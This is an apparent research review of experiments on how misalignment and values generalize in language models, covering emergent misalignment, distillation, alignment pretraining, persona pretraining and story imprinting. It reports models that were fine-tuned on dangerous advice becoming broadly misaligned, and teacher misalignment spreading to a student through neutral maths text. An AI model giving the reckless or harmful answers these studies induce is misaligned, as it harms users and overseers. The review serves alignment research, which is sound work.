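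The training task also affected the overall rate of misalignment. For Olmo 3, the average rate across all 12 combinations was 63% after training on tutoring and 24% after training on summaries. The topic hardly mattered, with averages between 46% and 48%. However, the summaries were a milder dataset, because the researchers had relaxed their standard for a misaligned summary to collect enough examples.

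As with the format effects that Li and colleagues found, a bundle of attitudes cannot explain why the task matters. Speaker inference can explain some of it, because a one-sided summary is weaker evidence of bad intentions than dangerous medical advice. Some requests also leave little room for harm. Prompts like "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" drew more misaligned answers than prompts like a question about whether a grandmother's rules for cooking steak are right.

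All 12 datasets show much the same recklessness, and the experiment measures how far it generalizes to new settings, so the grid doesn't directly test whether different values shift together.

Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment can spread through text that expresses no attitudes. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. Both models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but only the teacher was misaligned. The training text consisted of correct solutions to maths problems, which neither model had written. The student's rate of misaligned answers still rose from about 7% to 22%. The solutions contained no information about the teacher's values, so the shift must have come from small differences in the teacher's predictions. The content of a fine-tuning set therefore doesn't always explain why a model's values changed.

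### A small model in an invented world

To control pretraining as well, Askin and colleagues invented an artificial language and trained GPT-2 small on nothing else. The larger of the language's two versions has 64 hidden "steps", which stand for ideas. Each step can appear as several different strings of symbols, much as people can phrase an idea in several ways. A topic is a set of 16 steps, with rules for which can follow which. A prompt is a path through three to six steps, and the task determines which of those steps belong in the answer.

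Every task has two acceptable kinds of answer, A and B. In one task, for example, A is the last step on the path and B is the first. The researchers pretrained the model on both kinds, then fine-tuned it to give only A answers on every task, and called the result "aligned". They then made the model "misaligned" by training it for a few steps on B answers to one task in one topic. The labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are arbitrary here, so the experiment is about how a change spreads, not about harm.

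Again, the change varied more by task than by topic. In the smaller version of the language, with five topics and six tasks, misaligned answers on the trained task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in every topic, even one almost unrelated to the training topic. On the other tasks, the rise ranged from 0 to 78 points and was largest for a task that, like the trained one, depended on counting steps.

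The pretraining text seems to have contained no attitude bundles. According to the paper, the researchers chose the kind of answer separately for each example, so a misaligned answer on one task gave no information about the others. The change still spread across tasks, perhaps because they needed similar calculations or because the model had learned the aligned answers to all of them in one stage of fine-tuning. Joint shifts therefore don't require correlations in pretraining text, though such correlations could still be one cause.

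Askin and colleagues next varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining text from 32.5% to 100%. The share made little difference when they fine-tuned the model on the easiest task, with 15% to 18% of answers outside the trained task and topic misaligned. When they fine-tuned it on the hardest task, that rate rose with the share, from about 7% to 15%. It also rose relative to the rate on the trained task and topic, from 20% of that rate to 37%, so the wider spread wasn't just a result of stronger training. They suggest that a model needs to see many misaligned answers to a hard task before it can learn a general way of producing them.

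This experiment changed how common misaligned answers were in the pretraining text, but not which answers went together. For the hard task, the change spread furthest when every answer in that text was misaligned, even though answers that don't vary can't be correlated. The result is about how familiar a kind of answer is, which the bundle explanation makes no prediction about.

Researchers could use the same artificial language to pretrain two copies of a model, with little compute, on text that differs only in which attitudes go together. Two invented authors would write the text. In one version, the author who gives misaligned answers on task A also gives them on task B, while in the other version that author gives aligned answers on B. Fine-tuning both copies on misaligned answers to A would then show whether answers to B shift more in the copy trained on the first version.

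### Changing what the text says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did change the text that language models learn from, on a much larger scale. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

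The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios, only some of which had matching synthetic documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
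| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Post-training reduced some of these effects of the pretraining text but did not remove them. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the four kinds of pretraining text protected consistently better than the others.

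This is a weak test of the bundle explanation because the researchers changed what AI systems do in the text but kept most of the writing by and about people. If models connect reckless advice with cruelty because of human authors and characters, all four models could still have learned the connection. The change would also leave a general axis from good to bad in place. The result does suggest that stories about evil machines are not necessary for the shift, since the researchers had filtered out names like HAL 9000 and Skynet along with most negative writing about AI.

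Their personality tests are slightly more relevant to the question. The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but hardly changed its scores on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. In people, psychopathy tends to go with low agreeableness, one of the Big Five, so a model that had learned the human pattern should have become more agreeable too. A multiple-choice questionnaire may be too crude to detect such a change in a small base model.

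### Compassion for animals and people

Some researchers have paired values or traits in a model's training text, which makes it possible to test whether they later shift together. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (April 2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried this with animal welfare. During midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses selected documents, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports. The documents described helpful, honest and harmless AI systems as naturally developing empathy for animals, and concern for welfare as leading to better results, but never told the reader to care about animals.

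The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained about 27 times as much training text, so the difference in format may not explain the gap. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instructions.

The trained model also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents did not mention. This is a joint value shift, and surveys may well find that concern for animals goes with concern for people. But the two are so close in meaning that the model could have connected them without learning that the same people tend to hold both. A better test would use a second set of documents, in which the AI systems that care about animals are careless or dishonest. If the model learns from which traits appear together, a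 helpful assistant trained on these documents should be less compassionate than one trained on the originals.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh expect the association to run only from the idea of a good assistant to compassion. If so, training on one value could shift another even though training on the second does not shift the first, which no survey correlation would predict.

### Values introduced from the start of pretraining

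In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave a model the values of a single invented speaker. They used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. In about a tenth of the documents, they inserted a short first-person comment that judged the text by the articles of a written constitution. The same special marker introduced each comment and, later, the assistant's replies.

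One model saw these comments throughout pretraining, and another saw the same comments only near the end. After identical post-training, the model that saw them throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The other model ranked learning and creativity highest, as did the models that had seen no comments. The model that saw the comments throughout also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. In smaller models trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points.

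The priorities changed more broadly than the training examples covered, but the constitution may have supplied the reasons for the change. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, wrote the comments, and its priorities may have carried over through them. The final ranking strongly resembled those of leading commercial models. If Qwen's priorities did carry over, a bundle still passed through text, but it came from another model instead of the public.

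Another experiment by Minder and colleagues is close to the test that the bundle explanation needs. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, trained on the rest, and gave the model prompts that would normally call for the missing article. The model that had seen comments throughout pretraining still cited the article, at 21% of its usual rate on average across five articles, while the model without comments never did. So training on some of the articles led the model to cite another that it had seen only in pretraining. However, a model can cite an article without holding the value it describes, and a general habit of quoting the constitution could produce this result.

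The post-training answers also had to sound like the invented speaker. When the researchers used ordinary answers to the same requests, most of the advantage in the moral dilemmas disappeared. A pattern learned in pretraining may therefore have little effect until fine-tuning connects it with the assistant.

### Characters with arbitrary habits

The best evidence that models learn which traits go together comes from *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026. Its experiment with odd habits used two sets of stories. In one set, helpful people start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive people start talking about crows. The other set swaps the two habits. Neither logic nor meaning connects helpfulness with bees, so the link can only come from the stories.

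Kimi-K2.6 picked up the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%, averaged over both sets. When a system prompt told the same model to be dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became more common than the helpful one's. The base model DeepSeek-V3.1 Base showed a similar pattern after training on the stories, though the effect was much weaker when the stories were mixed with other text, as they would be in pretraining.

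Another character was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers added more of these traits to the system prompt, the model mostly became more likely to show the habit that went with them. A bundle should work in roughly this way, because each additional trait makes the character easier to recognise.

The social position of the characters who hold an opinion can also affect whether a model favours it. In one set of stories about moral philosophy, characters from elite universities were concerned for future generations, and those from less prestigious universities were concerned for people alive today. GPT-4.1 trained on this set favoured future generations in 55% of its free-form answers. The figure was 21% when the stories reversed the pairing and 27% when they assigned universities at random. The two views were equally common in every set, so the difference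 came from who held them. Converse thought that social position ties many human attitudes together in a similar way.

One experiment looked at how tastes shift across activities. Some stories used body language to suggest that a helpful character enjoyed spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, while others suggested the reverse. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between tasks, including two kinds that had not appeared in the stories.

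| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference suggested | 43% | 36% |
| Character likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Character dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

A liking for spreadsheets spread to logic puzzles, as it might in a person, but both are analytical tasks, so their similarity in meaning could explain the spread. A dislike of spreadsheets hardly spread. If a single correlation between the two tastes were responsible, the liking and the dislike should have spread about equally.

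These experiments show that a model can learn an arbitrary pairing from text and apply it when it plays a matching character, but not that fine-tuning on one trait then brings out the other. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a model that has learned both sets of habits, using dismissive answers that never mention birds or insects. If it began to talk about crows, and a model trained on the swapped stories began to talk about bees, the joint shift could only have come from the text.
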